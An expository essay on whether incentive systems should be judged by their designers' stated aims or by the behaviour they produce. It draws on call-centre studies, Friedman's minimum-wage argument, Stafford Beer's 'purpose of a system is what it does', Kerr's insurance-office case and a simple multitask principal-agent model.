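# Judging incentive systems by stated intentions or by the behaviour they produce

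## Two intentions and one behaviour: what is being judged

An incentive system is a rule that attaches rewards or penalties to what people do, together with the measurements the rule depends on. Examples include sales commissions, bonuses for teachers whose pupils do well in exams, speeding fines and taxes on sugary drinks. Such rules are introduced for a purpose, but people sometimes respond to them in ways that nobody planned. Economists, psychologists, management researchers and systems theorists have studied these rules for decades and still disagree about whether the people in charge of a rule should judge it by what they meant it to achieve or by what people do under it.

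### The parts of an incentive system

A bank runs a telephone help line, and its managers say they want customers to get quick and useful answers. This is the stated aim, which is what the designer says the system is for. The designer is whoever sets the rule and can change it. The phone system counts the calls each agent finishes, and this count is the measurement. The bank pays agents £1.50 for each finished call. This formula is the reward rule, which turns a measurement into a reward or penalty, and it stays the same whatever aim the managers announce. The agents are the participants, because their pay depends on the rule, and what they do on the phone is the behaviour.

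The reward rule does not always favour behaviour that serves the stated aim. An agent who earns £1.50 a call and spends six minutes on each finishes ten an hour and earns £15. If a customer has a complicated problem that takes half an hour, the agent earns £1.50 in that time instead of the usual £7.50. An agent who hangs up after ten seconds earns the same £1.50 as one who solves the problem. Hanging up to raise the count is gaming, which means raising the measured result in ways that do not serve the stated aim.

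Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, analysed a full year of calls to the small call centre of an Israeli bank. About 450,000 callers asked for an agent in 1999. From January to October, 7% of conversations lasted less than ten seconds. The manager discovered that most of these came from agents who hung up on customers to get extra rest. The bank took steps against the practice in October, and the share was 2% over the last two months of the year. Brown and colleagues write that such hang-ups are not uncommon in call centres and are often caused by incentive schemes that put too much weight on short calls or the number of calls. At this bank, however, the motive they report is rest, not pay.

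Other evidence for the link to pay is weaker. Dongyuan Zhan of the UCL School of Management, quoted in Bdaily (2019), said that employees rewarded per call often ring customers just to hang up on them. Call Centre Helper, a trade publication, describes an unnamed centre that gave a prize to the agent who answered the most calls in a day. Most agents answered 50 to 70. The winner answered 120, but when managers finally listened to his calls, they found them seriously below standard. Neither source shows how common this behaviour is.

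### Where intention enters

Someone who asks "what did they intend?" about an incentive system may mean the designer's stated aim or the participants' stated motives. Participants' stated motives are what they say moves them or what they say they would do.

Truthdig's *Why Your Call 'Is Very Important' to a Customer Service Worker* reproduces one participant's account from The Guardian. Her hourly wages came to between $18,000 and $21,000 a year, and she says nobody takes the job for those wages. Recruiters attract people with a monthly performance bonus, which can add several hundred dollars to their pay. It depends heavily on how many seconds each call lasts. The bonus is an extrinsic incentive, a reward or penalty that comes from outside the activity itself. Another agent might say that she enjoys untangling people's problems, or feels she owes them an answer. Interest, duty and care for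 others are intrinsic motives, reasons to act that need no outside reward. A third might say that he is not the sort of man who hangs up on a customer. That is an identity-linked motive, which comes from being, or wanting to be, a certain kind of person. One agent can have all of these motives at once, and an extrinsic incentive can weaken a motive that was already there, an effect researchers call crowding out.

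A stated aim deserves as much caution as a stated motive, because a designer's public reason may not be the real one. Philosophers distinguish a reason that favours an action from the reason for which somebody does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates this with a Chancellor, the minister in charge of taxes, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity is a reason in favour of the tax, and may also be her reason for introducing it. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Shoppers would face the same prices either way. Unless they found out about the husband and reacted to that, researchers studying what they drank could not tell whether the Chancellor was honest or corrupt.

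### Two accounts of the same act

Suppose an agent at the bank hangs up on a customer with a complicated question. An intention-based account explains this by her aim, such as getting a rest or a bigger bonus. An incentive-based account explains it by the rewards in her situation. The bank pays as much for a ten-second call as for a long one, so its agents tend to cut calls short.

The incentive-based account does not need any claim about what the agent was thinking. According to Protevi (2016), in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, the philosopher Satz and the political scientist Ferejohn argue that rational choice theory need not be read as a theory of individual psychology, though most philosophers read it that way. Where a social position strongly constrains people, one can impute interests to whoever occupies it and explain their behaviour by features of the environment.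 Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, adds that such an explanation may show why a pattern of behaviour is robust without showing how it began. An agent may have started hanging up because she had a headache, and her colleagues may have copied her. The pay rule would explain why the habit would probably return if the manager sacked them all and hired replacements.

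Both accounts can be true of the same hang-up, but they lead to different repairs. A manager who thinks in terms of intentions will talk to the agent, retrain her, discipline her or look for more conscientious recruits. A manager who thinks in terms of incentives will leave the staff alone and change the rule, perhaps by paying for problems solved or by paying a flat wage. Which repair is better depends on facts that neither account supplies. If only two out of sixty agents working under the same rule hang up, talking to those two may be enough. If most agents do it, and new ones pick it up within weeks, replacing people will achieve little.

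An experiment can separate the two by varying the rule among similar people. Gallen, Gallen and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives, Distortions, and Peers*, hired students to telephone past donors to an American charity and ask for pledges, which the donors could later honour by post. They randomly assigned callers to either a flat $10 an hour or a commission on pledges, in most versions 60% of their value. Notices on every desk forbade asking anyone for money except the person on the list, and pushing a pledge card on a reluctant donor. Recordings showed that flat-rate callers asked the wrong person in about 0.5% of calls and pushed the card in about 1.5%. The commission raised the first rate by roughly one percentage point and the second by about two.

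The pay scheme changed what callers did, and a manager who looked only for bad characters would have missed that. Yet even on commission the great majority of calls broke neither rule, so the pay scheme cannot explain why a particular caller cheated on a particular call. Of the students whom the researchers assigned to the flat rate, 80% agreed to work, against 67% of those assigned to commission, and no commissioned caller who heard that a flat rate was coming stayed on for it. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from sorting, meaning who joined or left, rather than from anyone behaving differently. Only 30 callers ever turned up, so a few departures could affect the results a good deal.

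### Purpose, success and blame

People who argue about a scheme like the bank's often fail to separate the questions of what the system is for, whether it works, and who is to blame.

The obvious evidence of what an incentive system is for is what managers said and wrote when they set it up, although the management theorist Stafford Beer held that the purpose of a system is what it does. Those statements don't settle whether the system works. That requires comparing what happens under the rule with what would have happened without it. In the fundraising experiment, the flat-rate callers provided this comparison, but the verdict still depended on which result was counted. Commission raised pledges by almost 50%, whereas the charity wanted donations. Donations per call were slightly higher under commission, but the difference was not statistically significant and came from a single very large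 gift. Once Gallen and colleagues capped large gifts at $375, donors called by commissioned callers gave 17% less.

In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) gave 623 people short stories in which a character did or did not mean harm, and harm did or did not follow. The readers rated the intention, the harm and the blame. Intention predicted blame far better than outcome did, with standardised coefficients of 0.70 and 0.26. Praise for helpful acts depended more on outcome. People who imagined themselves as the victim also gave more weight to the outcome, so a customer whom an agent has just cut off would probably judge the bank more harshly than an onlooker who knows that the managers meant well.

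A designer can also be wrong without being at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from Judith Thomson in which a man flips a light switch and, by a freak coincidence, causes a lightning flash that burns his neighbour. He ought not to have flipped the switch given all the facts, but he did nothing wrong given what he knew. A manager who brings in pay per call may be in a similar position, but with less of an excuse, since hang-ups are a familiar problem under such schemes.

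Much confusion comes from answering one of these questions with evidence about another. When a customer complains about dropped calls and the manager points to the bank's commitment to service, he answers a question about effects with a statement of purpose. The customer makes the opposite mistake if she concludes that the bank must want to get rid of her. That mistake is easy to make. *Means to an end*, a paper on moral reasoning, notes that people readily explain things by goals even when they know the physical cause, as when they say that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe.

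### Friedman's remark

The best-known statement in favour of judging by behaviour comes from the American economist Milton Friedman. In an interview with Richard Heffner on the public television programme *The Open Mind*, broadcast on 7 December 1975 according to the notes to the clip *Maintaining a Free Society*, Friedman said it was a great mistake "to judge policies and programs by their intentions rather than their results". He said he admired people with soft hearts, but that the softness very often reached their heads, because programmes for the poor almost always had the opposite effect from the one their sponsors intended.

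In the exchange that Thingfinder (2020) reproduces, Heffner asked for an example and Friedman chose the minimum wage. A minimum wage law is an incentive system in the sense above, since it penalises employers who pay less than a set amount. In the fuller extract in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2015), Friedman argued that the law's well-meaning sponsors think they are helping poor workers, but that employers will not hire people whose skills do not justify the legal wage. He pointed to a teenage unemployment rate more than twice the overall rate.

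People who quote the remark alone miss two things in its context. First, Friedman did consider intentions. He claimed that bad programmes almost always have two sets of sponsors, the do-gooders and the special interests who use them as front men, and for the minimum wage he named the trade unions. This claim about hidden aims is separate from the claim about jobs. Second, in another part of the interview, which Cafe Hayek's *Milton on Fire* (2006) reprints, he said that people are selfish in one area of their lives and generous in another. When Heffner suggested that human greed was a reason for government to step in, Friedman replied that government would only put power into the hands of other selfish people. On that view, the designer of an incentive system needs watching as much as the participants do.

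Friedman's example also shows that the maxim settles little. Teenagers might have a high unemployment rate even without a minimum wage, so the figure he gave can't by itself show the policy's effect. The economist Michael Reich argued on Princeton University's *The Work Goes On* (2025) that a higher minimum wage helps low-wage employers fill posts and keep staff, saying it "doesn't kill jobs. It kills job vacancies." According to the notes to the Cato Institute's *Was Milton Friedman Wrong about the Minimum Wage?* (2026), Friedman had expected careful research to bring economists to an overwhelming consensus against the policy. Reich and Friedman agree that results should decide the matter but disagree about what the results are.

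### Does anyone judge by intentions?

An obvious objection to Friedman is that almost nobody holds the position he attacked. Hardly any politician will say that a policy is good even though it fails everyone it touches. Still, the accusation is common. In his Times column *Politics is increasingly about motives, not results*, Matt Ridley complained of "an epidemic of good intentions and bad outcomes" and said that politicians choose policies on the basis of good intentions.

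The economist Bryan Caplan took up the objection in the Bet On It blog post *Is "Intentions=Results" a Straw Man?* He cited a Washington Post profile of the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association, which said the society's influence could mean fewer environmental and health regulations and fewer protections for transgender people. Caplan suggested that most readers would leap to the conclusion that the environment and health will get worse, simply because the laws are intended to improve them. He added that until he began to read economics in his last year of high school, "Intentions=Results was precisely how I saw the world". On this view, people make the inference without noticing, which is why nobody defends it.

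Some commenters on the same Econlib post (2019) were not convinced. One pointed out that the newspaper had chosen its words carefully, since "fewer regulations" does not imply that the environment will suffer. Another reported meeting people who openly say that politicians should be judged by their intentions, because outside forces keep well-meaning leaders from getting results. That argument has some merit for assigning blame, but very little for deciding whether to keep the policy.

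A laboratory experiment provides stronger evidence than one man's memory of high school and one newspaper paragraph. In *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2016), participants voted on changes to the rules of a game. A majority rejected changes that carried a direct cost but would have helped the group out of a social dilemma, in which each person gains from an act that leaves everyone worse off if all do it. Participants also supported changes that brought a direct benefit but created such a dilemma. They underestimated how much a new rule would change the other players' behaviour, and the researchers showed that this mistaken belief helped cause the bad votes.

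Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, found the same resistance. Only 27.5% of votes went to a tax designed to correct harmful behaviour, though it would have left the group better off. They then redesigned the incentives to make the reform appeal even to voters who misjudged how others would adjust, and support rose to as much as 70%.

These experiments support a narrower claim than Caplan's. The voters tried to judge by results, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they cared about good intentions for their own sake. But they predicted the results as though everyone would go on behaving as before. A bank manager does the same if she estimates the cost of the new scheme by multiplying last month's total calls by £1.50.

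## Whether a system's purpose is what it does

The customer who concludes that her bank must want to get rid of her could cite a famous maxim from Stafford Beer's *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), "The purpose of a system is what it does." Beer was a British management consultant who promoted cybernetics, the science of how large systems regulate themselves. His followers often shorten the maxim to POSIWID, an acronym that Bill Livingstone made up after hearing Beer use the phrase in a 1986 speech, according to POSIWID's *Approach*. Taken literally, the maxim means that one purpose of the help line is to cut callers off, whatever the managers say. But people who quote it mean different things by "purpose", and some of those meanings are much easier to defend than others.

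### Beer's maxim

Harish (2022), in *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID*, quotes the sentences Beer wrote on either side of the maxim. Before it, Beer wrote that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions". After it, he wrote that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is "to do what it consistently fails to do". The advice about actions is hard to dispute. The remark about failure goes much further, because it would let an observer rule out a purpose just because nobody has managed to achieve it.

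Beer illustrated the maxim with complaints from his own life. A car company supplied spare parts by moving them between repair shops, so slowly that his car developed new faults before his garage could fix the old one. Beer guessed that the company saw this as a way to avoid tying up money in parts, but for him as a customer it was a system for not supplying them. He lived in west Wales, forty miles from a mainline station, which he had to reach on a small diesel train full of noisy tourists, with no carriage for smokers. He concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail, and that the purpose of the diesel train was to stop him from working or smoking on the way.

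Beer admitted that such examples might be absurd, but he concluded from them that the observer imputes a system's purpose. A company accountant and a stranded motorist can impute different purposes to the same parts scheme, and both can be right, because neither claims to know what anyone at the company intended. Harish adds that the observer chooses what to count as the system.

Beer returned to the maxim in October 2001, in an address at the University of Valladolid in Spain, where he was receiving an honorary doctorate. Squishy Computer's *POSIWID* quotes him as saying that the maxim stood for "bald fact", and that this was a better place to start than good intentions, moral judgement or ignorance of the circumstances. The passage therefore supports neither a customer who calls the bank wicked nor a manager who says it means well.

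### Purposes that nobody has

Donella Meadows put a similar idea more carefully in *Thinking in Systems*, writing that we deduce purposes from behaviour, "not from rhetoric or stated goals". If a frog turns right and catches a fly, then turns left and catches another, an observer can tell that it is after flies, whichever way it turns. Meadows applied the same reasoning to governments, concluding that if one announces that it wants to protect the environment but puts little money or effort into doing so, environmental protection is not its purpose.

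She also thought a system could have a purpose that none of the people in it shared. Desperate people want relief from psychological pain, dealers and bankers want money, governments ban drugs and use the police to enforce the ban, and neighbours care more about protecting themselves than helping addicts recover. Together they keep addiction and crime going, though none of them intends to.

Graham Berrisford suspects in *Meadows' generalizations* that Meadows blurred aims with outcomes, and her examples support this. Low spending on the environment is evidence of what ministers care about, because they decide the spending, but the level of drug addiction is not evidence that anybody wants addiction. A reader who takes both examples as showing "purpose" in the same sense could easily infer that if something keeps happening, somebody wants it.

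The American sociologist Robert Merton had already proposed separate words to prevent that slide. *Manifest and Latent Functions* (Merton, 1957) defines a manifest function as a consequence that helps a person or group to adapt and that the people involved intended. A latent function also helps them, but they neither intended nor recognised it. His example was the rain ceremonies of the Hopi people of the American Southwest. The ceremonies do not bring rain, but calling them superstition for that reason does not explain why people keep holding them. Merton suggested that they bring the scattered members of the group together and strengthen its identity.

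Merton applied the distinction to pay as well. He wrote that an investigator who asks only whether a new wage plan has cut staff turnover or raised output is letting the employer choose the question. A sociologist would also ask what the plan does to the workers' trade union. But Merton warned against assuming that a practice which fails at its official purpose must survive through "manipulation by powerful subgroups in the society". His vocabulary can express most of what Beer and Meadows wanted to say without calling an effect a purpose. As the historian Jerry Muller explains in *A Mertonian Toolkit*, Merton's word for harmful effects, such as dropped calls, was dysfunction.

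### Alexander's objections

Many people who use the maxim today mean something stronger than Beer did. Anil Dash (2024), in *Systems*, advises readers to start by assuming that a system's results, good or bad, are exactly what its designers built it to produce. The programmer Nelhage separates two uses of the maxim. Some people use it as advice to analyse what a system does, which Nelhage considers useful but almost a truism. Others use it to infer that if a system keeps doing harm, the people who run it probably intend the harm. Nelhage thinks this inference is sometimes useful but easy to overuse.

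In 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against the maxim by applying it to ordinary cases. It would imply that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two thirds of its patients, that the purpose of the Ukrainian army is to get stuck in a years-long stalemate with Russia, and that the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. He considers all three obviously false. The hospital tries to cure everyone but cancer is hard to cure, the Ukrainian army is trying to win against an opponent that is also trying to win, and the emissions are a side effect of moving people. He also points out that nearly every war has a loser, so by the maxim half of the world's armies would have the purpose of losing.

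He searched X to see how people used the maxim and found that most simply praised it. The rest almost always took a result they disliked and concluded that evil people had designed the system to hurt them. He suggested that anyone tempted by the maxim should instead say "There is no such thing as an unintended consequence", to make their position clear.

Systems thinkers also object to the term "side effect". The ecologist Garrett Hardin, whom Meadows quotes, thought it meant roughly "effects which I hadn't foreseen or don't want to think about". Alexander defends the term by imagining a city department that exists to emit as much carbon dioxide as possible, and whose pipes people sometimes ride motorcycles along. The department and the bus service would both move people and emit gas, but most of us would say they had different purposes. The difference would also show in their behaviour,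 since only the bus service would want free electric buses if both were offered them.

Alexander's strongest argument is against Beer's remark that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it consistently fails to do. A commenter named Charles Lehman had defended this remark as the useful part of the maxim. *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* answers with the example of Iran's intelligence agency, which by Alexander's account consistently fails to stop Israel from infiltrating and attacking the country's nuclear programme. Suppose two people try to predict what the agency will do next, and only one of them may assume that it wants to keep Israeli spies out. That person will expect its officers to question security staff and intercept Israeli messages. The other knows that the agency has failed before, but that alone gives no clue whether its officers will now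 hunt for spies or do something unrelated. The first person will predict better, so stating the aim is useful even though the agency fails at it.

He made the same argument about the hospital. He expects that its managers would eventually adopt any cheap and easy way to cure more patients. But if the cure rate was heading for 70% and someone proposed getting a recovered alcoholic doctor to start drinking again to bring it back to 66%, the managers would fire that person at once. Both reactions are what one would expect if the hospital's purpose were to cure as many patients as possible, rather than to cure two thirds of them.

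This argument refutes Beer's remark about failure, but it is much weaker against Meadows, because questioning guards and intercepting messages are also behaviour. A frog that lunged at flies all day and missed every one would still be trying to catch them, and an observer could tell this from the direction of its lunges. The argument also does not show that stated aims generally predict behaviour well. Anyone who believed the government in Meadows's example would have wrongly expected it to spend money on the environment.

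How well an incentive system's stated aim predicts behaviour also depends on whose behaviour it is. The bank's stated aim of quick and useful answers may be a good guide to what its managers will do when they hear about dropped calls, but it is a poor guide to what agents paid £1.50 a call will do, because they are responding to the reward rule.

### Two replies

Aashish Reddy, another commenter, wanted to keep the maxim but restrict it. He later expanded his comment into an essay, *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes*, which contrasts results that come from "difficult battles with reality" with results that come from a system's own incentives. Britain's Civil Service may see its goal as rapid and innovative change, but it rewards caution and slowness, so Reddy thinks its behaviour is the best approximation to its purpose. Such a system could get different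 results by changing its structure, he argues, whereas a cancer hospital mostly could not. He would apply this reasoning even to an army. If Ukraine's generals could make changes that would massively improve their chances but did not, he thinks it would be reasonable to wonder whether the army's real purpose was something else, such as giving status to certain elites.

Alexander replied that "purpose" is just another word for "goal". On his view, saying that the Civil Service's goal is rapid change but perverse incentives prevent it leaves nothing out. Reddy answered that goals exist in people's minds, whereas purposes belong to systems. The founders, the present leaders and the staff may all have different goals, and it is not clear whose should count. He added that a bird's wings have a purpose, although nobody had the goal of making them.

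Much of this is a disagreement about the word "purpose", and either man could make nearly all his points in the other's terms. The rest is Reddy's factual claim that some bad results come from the incentives and would go away if the incentives changed. That claim fits incentive systems well and is the part of the maxim most worth keeping, but it does not prove a hidden motive. Pay per call may well cause the hang-ups, and the bank could abolish it tomorrow, but the managers may not have noticed its effect.

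To address this gap, a commenter called Rob pointed out that Beer spent his career listening to clients describe systems that did not achieve their purposes, and that the clients could resist change by repeating what those purposes were. On Rob's reading, people who know what a system does and keep it anyway have tacitly accepted its results as its real purpose. He illustrated this with a joke about a man who gets a new cat from the shelter each time coyotes eat his outdoor cat, and whose neighbour remarks that he seems to be feeding shelter cats to coyotes.

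Alexander agreed that this made more sense, but only as a reply to someone who says that a system must never change because its designers meant well, and he doubted that many such people exist. He predicted that defenders of a city's policy on homelessness would say that their own group does good work, that the policy needs more money, that it is better than nothing, or that the proposed reform is a secret plan to gut it. He offered no survey to support this. The prediction sounds plausible, but people who had come to accept the policy's results would probably offer the same defences.

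The weakness in Rob's reading is that accepting a result is very different from aiming at it. New York accepts the exhaust because it wants the buses, and the man in the joke presumably accepts the coyotes because he wants to let his cats out. Keeping a system shows only that the people in charge do not think its known results are bad enough to justify the cost or trouble of changing it.

The reading also assumes that somebody is in charge. According to Alexander, some groups in San Francisco try to build shelters for homeless people, while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Each group does what it says it does, and their efforts cancel out. No particular person or group is keeping homelessness going, so nobody's acceptance of it could reveal the system's purpose.

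### Telling a hidden aim from a mistake

Alexander says that systems fail for many reasons and advises looking closely to find out which. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't specify what to look for. Behaviour alone often fits several aims. He mentions the American ban on selling advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would look much the same whether the president wanted to slow Chinese AI, slow cryptocurrency mining, hurt Nvidia's chief executive or keep Chinese teenagers away from video games. Observers who feel sure of the president's aim rely partly on what officials said and who lobbied them.

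A bad result under an incentive system may come from a hard task, a side effect, a design mistake or a hidden aim. Four questions help to tell these causes apart.

| Explanation | Did the designer know of the result? | Could the designer change it? | Who gains from it? | What happens when someone offers a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task (uncured patients) | Yes | Not with the means available | Nobody in charge | The designer takes cheap improvements |
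| Side effect (bus exhaust) | Usually | Only at some cost to the main benefit | Nobody, from the effect itself | The designer takes a repair that keeps the benefit |
| Design mistake (hang-ups that no manager foresaw) | Not at first | Yes, by rewriting the rule | Some participants, by luck | The designer rewrites the rule |
| Hidden aim (a tax that secretly helps a minister's husband) | Yes | Yes | The designer or an ally | The designer blocks the repair or undoes it later |

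If a system's designers didn't know it would produce a result, that is evidence against a hidden aim, but their ignorance can be deliberate. According to Muller, Merton's 1936 essay on unanticipated consequences listed ignorance and error as causes, along with a third he called "the imperious immediacy of interest". A person can want the intended result so much that he chooses to ignore the others.

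In *The Culpabliss Error*, a speech for his seventieth birthday, Stafford Beer (1996) coined the word "culpabliss" for culpable ignorance of consequences. One of his examples was a law in a Canadian Prairie Province meant to protect women who hitch-hiked alone. If a woman accused a driver of rape, the court had to accept her testimony. In Beer's telling, this made it so risky for a man on his own to offer a lift that the women were left stranded by the roadside. He gives no figures, but the story shows how a designer can be careless about a result without wanting it, whether or not the designer deserves blame.

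Asking whether the designer could change the result is useful only if the question is limited to what the designer controls. One of Alexander's commenters argued that a hospital is "designed" to cure 66% of its patients, because a system that cured 99% would look very different. Alexander replied that the hospital's managers have certainly thought of getting more money, but insurers and donors won't provide it. Widening the system until it includes somebody who can fix the problem eventually means analysing the whole of America.

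Who gains from a system is the weakest evidence of its purpose, because somebody gains from almost every problem. Several commenters suggested that any organisation which exists to solve a problem has an interest in keeping that problem going. Alexander asked them whether fires would become rarer if a city abolished its fire service. The management scholar Steven Kerr suggested that some people who hand out rewards secretly want the behaviour they complain about, but showing that they benefit from it is not enough to prove this in a particular case.

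The best evidence of a system's purpose is usually what happened when someone tried to repair it. The writer Leah Libresco Sargeant proposed a version of this test to Alexander, borrowing from the Catholic principle of double effect, which permits some harmful acts only if the person does not intend the harm. She asked whether the system would happily switch to doing the good without the bad if it could. Alexander worried that people within a system may answer differently from one another. A charity's donors and junior staff might gladly stop paying its chief executive a high salary, while the chief executive would not.

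An attempt at repair avoids some of this difficulty, because one can see who supported it and who resisted. The Israeli bank's effort to stop its agents hanging up on customers, for example, is hard to reconcile with a secret wish to be rid of customers. A refusal is harder to interpret, because people turn down reforms that are expensive or that they sincerely distrust. Refusal is most informative when the repair would cost little and leave the stated aim intact.

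### The test on a points scheme

In the same 1996 speech, Beer described an incentive system that could make people suspect a hidden aim. Britain wanted everyone to have access to education, he said, but it penalised institutions that widened their intake, because they scored too low on "a scheme of points that measures precisely the wrong thing". The scheme ran from A-levels, the exams that English pupils take at about eighteen, to university research.

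Suppose a college has 100 pupils and 40 get top grades. It then does what the government asks and admits 50 pupils with weaker records, of whom 10 get top grades. The college now has 50 pupils with top grades, but the share of its pupils who get them has dropped from 40% to 33%. If the points depend on that share, the government will penalise the college for doing what it asked.

Universities with many points received research money, used it to build research teams, and so earned more points. A university without a team got no money to build one and, Beer complained, was then criticised for not building one. Someone who took the maxim in its strong sense would say the purpose of the whole scheme was to keep weaker students out and enrich the elite universities.

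The fall in the college's share of top grades follows from simple arithmetic that officials could have worked out in advance, although Beer offers no evidence that they did. They could have changed the rule, for example by counting successful pupils or measuring pupils' progress since they arrived. Selective colleges gained, but they would have gained just as much if the effect was unintended, and it is hard to see what the government gained by penalising colleges that did as it asked. The penalty for wider access therefore looks most like a design mistake. However, Beer reports no attempt to fix it, and if ministers understood the arithmetic but refused to adopt a measure that cost no more, that would be a good reason to reconsider.

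The research money is harder to classify. The people who complained about missing teams may not have realised that their own formula was part of the cause. Money was limited, so any pound for a new team had to come from an established one, and the concentration of funding may have been a side effect of paying for the best work. It may also have been an open aim, since a government can say publicly that it prefers to back its strongest departments. To decide, one would need to know what the government said and how the leading universities reacted when anyone proposed a fund for newcomers.

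Beer attributed the contradictions to officials' faulty models of the world and accused nobody of a hidden aim. Earlier in the speech, he had said that a fair and peaceful society might be possible within a hundred years and that education existed to make sure it did not happen. But he explained this by saying that people can teach only what they know, which is how to produce the present mess.

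## How a reward rule becomes behaviour

Beer's college did what the government asked and lost points for doing it. Steven Kerr had described the same kind of mistake two decades earlier, in a 1975 article that became a management classic. He updated it with new examples in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995). Kerr begins by observing that most animals, including people, try to find out which activities bring rewards, then do those things, or pretend to, and often neglect almost everything else.

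Universities are one of Kerr's examples. Society hopes that professors will teach well, but universities reward them almost entirely for research. Teaching prizes go to a few people and bring little money, and other universities value publications far more than a teaching record. He concludes that it is rational for professors to concentrate on research even when their students suffer.

Kerr applied the same reasoning to war. An American soldier in the Second World War went home when the war was won, so he had a reason to obey orders that would help to win it. A soldier in Vietnam went home when his tour of duty ended, whether or not his side was winning, and officers were more likely to send a mutineer for rest than to punish him. Kerr thought this helped to explain why disobedience was more common in Vietnam. He admitted that he was oversimplifying somewhat, and the two wars differed in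 many other ways, so the comparison suggests an explanation but doesn't test it.

Kerr proposed four causes for such rules. Managers like simple, objective numbers, which suit predictable work but elsewhere lead people to pursue the number at the expense of the goal. Some parts of a job are also much easier to see than others, as a home run is easier to see than a hit that moves a teammate round the bases. Sometimes the cause is hypocrisy, and the people handing out the rewards are getting the behaviour they wanted. Kerr's example is American judges who promise voters to be tough on crime but get most of their campaign money from defence lawyers, in places where the law bars prosecutors from contributing. Finally, designers sometimes put fairness or morality ahead of efficiency. An army that sends each soldier home after a fixed tour spreads the danger more evenly, but gives up the incentive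 to win that soldiers have when they must stay until the war ends.

Only hypocrisy involves a hidden aim. Managers who choose a bad measure have made a design mistake, and the army has knowingly accepted a drawback to get something it values.

### An insurance office

Kerr's most detailed case is the health claims division of a large insurance company in the eastern United States. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they received too little but usually kept quiet when they received too much. Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two operations they had performed, and writing to ask would have lowered the percentage of claims paid within two days, which the company also measured. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

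The company gave annual raises of 5% for outstanding work, limited to two people per section, and 4% to nearly everyone else. Workers whose negligence might have got them sacked elsewhere received 3%. But anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the entire raise of 4% or 5%. On a salary of $20,000, the sums are as follows:

| What the employee does | Raise | Extra pay in the first year |
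|---|---|---|
| Outstanding work | 5% | $1,000 |
| Ordinary work | 4% | $800 |
| Grossly negligent work | 3% | $600 |
| Ordinary or outstanding work, with a third absence | None | $0 |

Excellent work therefore earned $200 more than ordinary work, while a third absence cost $800 or $1,000. In a section of twenty equally able people, each would have a one in ten chance of a top rating, so the average reward for trying would be about $20. Negligence also cost only $200, and Kerr reports that employees tended to ignore even the rule about paying out when in doubt. The company's accuracy measure was bad, but it had a limited effect because so little money depended on it.

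Employees could lose a raise under the attendance rule, and Kerr writes that the company hoped for performance, rewarded attendance and got attendance. However, his account suggests that it got fewer absences rather than more days at work. The company counted a ten-day absence as one absence. Suppose an employee is ill in early January and again in late June. If she comes back after two days and falls ill again on 1 July, she has three absences in six months and loses her raise. If she stays at home until the middle of July, the January absence no longer counts. The company paid people with twenty years' service 90% of their normal salary, tax-free, while they were away.

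Kerr gives no attendance figures, so the case shows which behaviour the rule made worthwhile, but not how many people behaved that way. He also accepts that some employees will care about doing their job well without any formal reward, though he writes that the employer is then "only a fortunate bystander". A good model of incentives therefore has to include the reasons people already have for working well.

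### The participant's problem

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer could not measure. Economists had usually analysed an employee with a single task, so that paying more for the task brought more of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom used the argument over paying teachers according to test scores as an example. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

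A simplified version of their model fits the agents on the bank's help line. An agent puts effort *x* into finishing calls, which the phone system counts, and effort *y* into solving difficult problems, which nobody measures. She chooses both to make this sum as large as possible:

b·x + m(x + y) − [½(x² + y²) + k·x·y]

The first term is her bonus, which pays *b* for each unit of *x*. The second is her intrinsic motivation, which applies equally to both kinds of work, with strength *m*. The square brackets contain the burden of the work on her, in tiredness and time. The squares mean that each extra unit of effort adds more to that burden than the one before. The last part means that effort on one task makes the other harder, and *k* measures how strongly the tasks compete.

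She will go on adding effort to a task until the next bit costs as much as it brings in. A little more *x* brings her b + m and costs x + k·y. A little more *y* brings her only m and costs y + k·x. Her best choice therefore satisfies two equations:

x + k·y = b + m

y + k·x = m

The second equation gives y = m − k·x. Putting this into the first gives x + k(m − k·x) = b + m, which rearranges to x(1 − k²) = b + m(1 − k). Since 1 − k² equals (1 − k)(1 + k), the solution is:

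x = m/(1 + k) + b/(1 − k²)

y = m/(1 + k) − k·b/(1 − k²)

Without a bonus, she divides her effort equally. The bonus increases her effort on finishing calls and reduces her effort on difficult problems. Suppose m = 1, k = 0.5, and a unit of *y* is worth three times as much to the bank as a unit of *x*.

| Bonus b | Finishing calls x | Solving problems y | Value to the bank, x + 3y | Cost of the bonus, b·x |
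|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At a bonus of 1, the agent works harder and the number her manager watches triples. But the bank gets less value than before and pays an extra 2. Because the bonus makes the job more attractive to her, the bank could cut her basic salary by as much as 1.33 without losing her, but it would still be worse off than with no bonus.

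The agent's choices depend on *b*, *m* and *k*, not on the bank's stated aim of quick and useful answers. The bank values a solved problem at three, but that number appears only in the bank's own calculation. The managers could double it, or rewrite their mission statement, and *x* and *y* would stay the same unless the new statement changed what the agents cared about or led the managers to change the rule.

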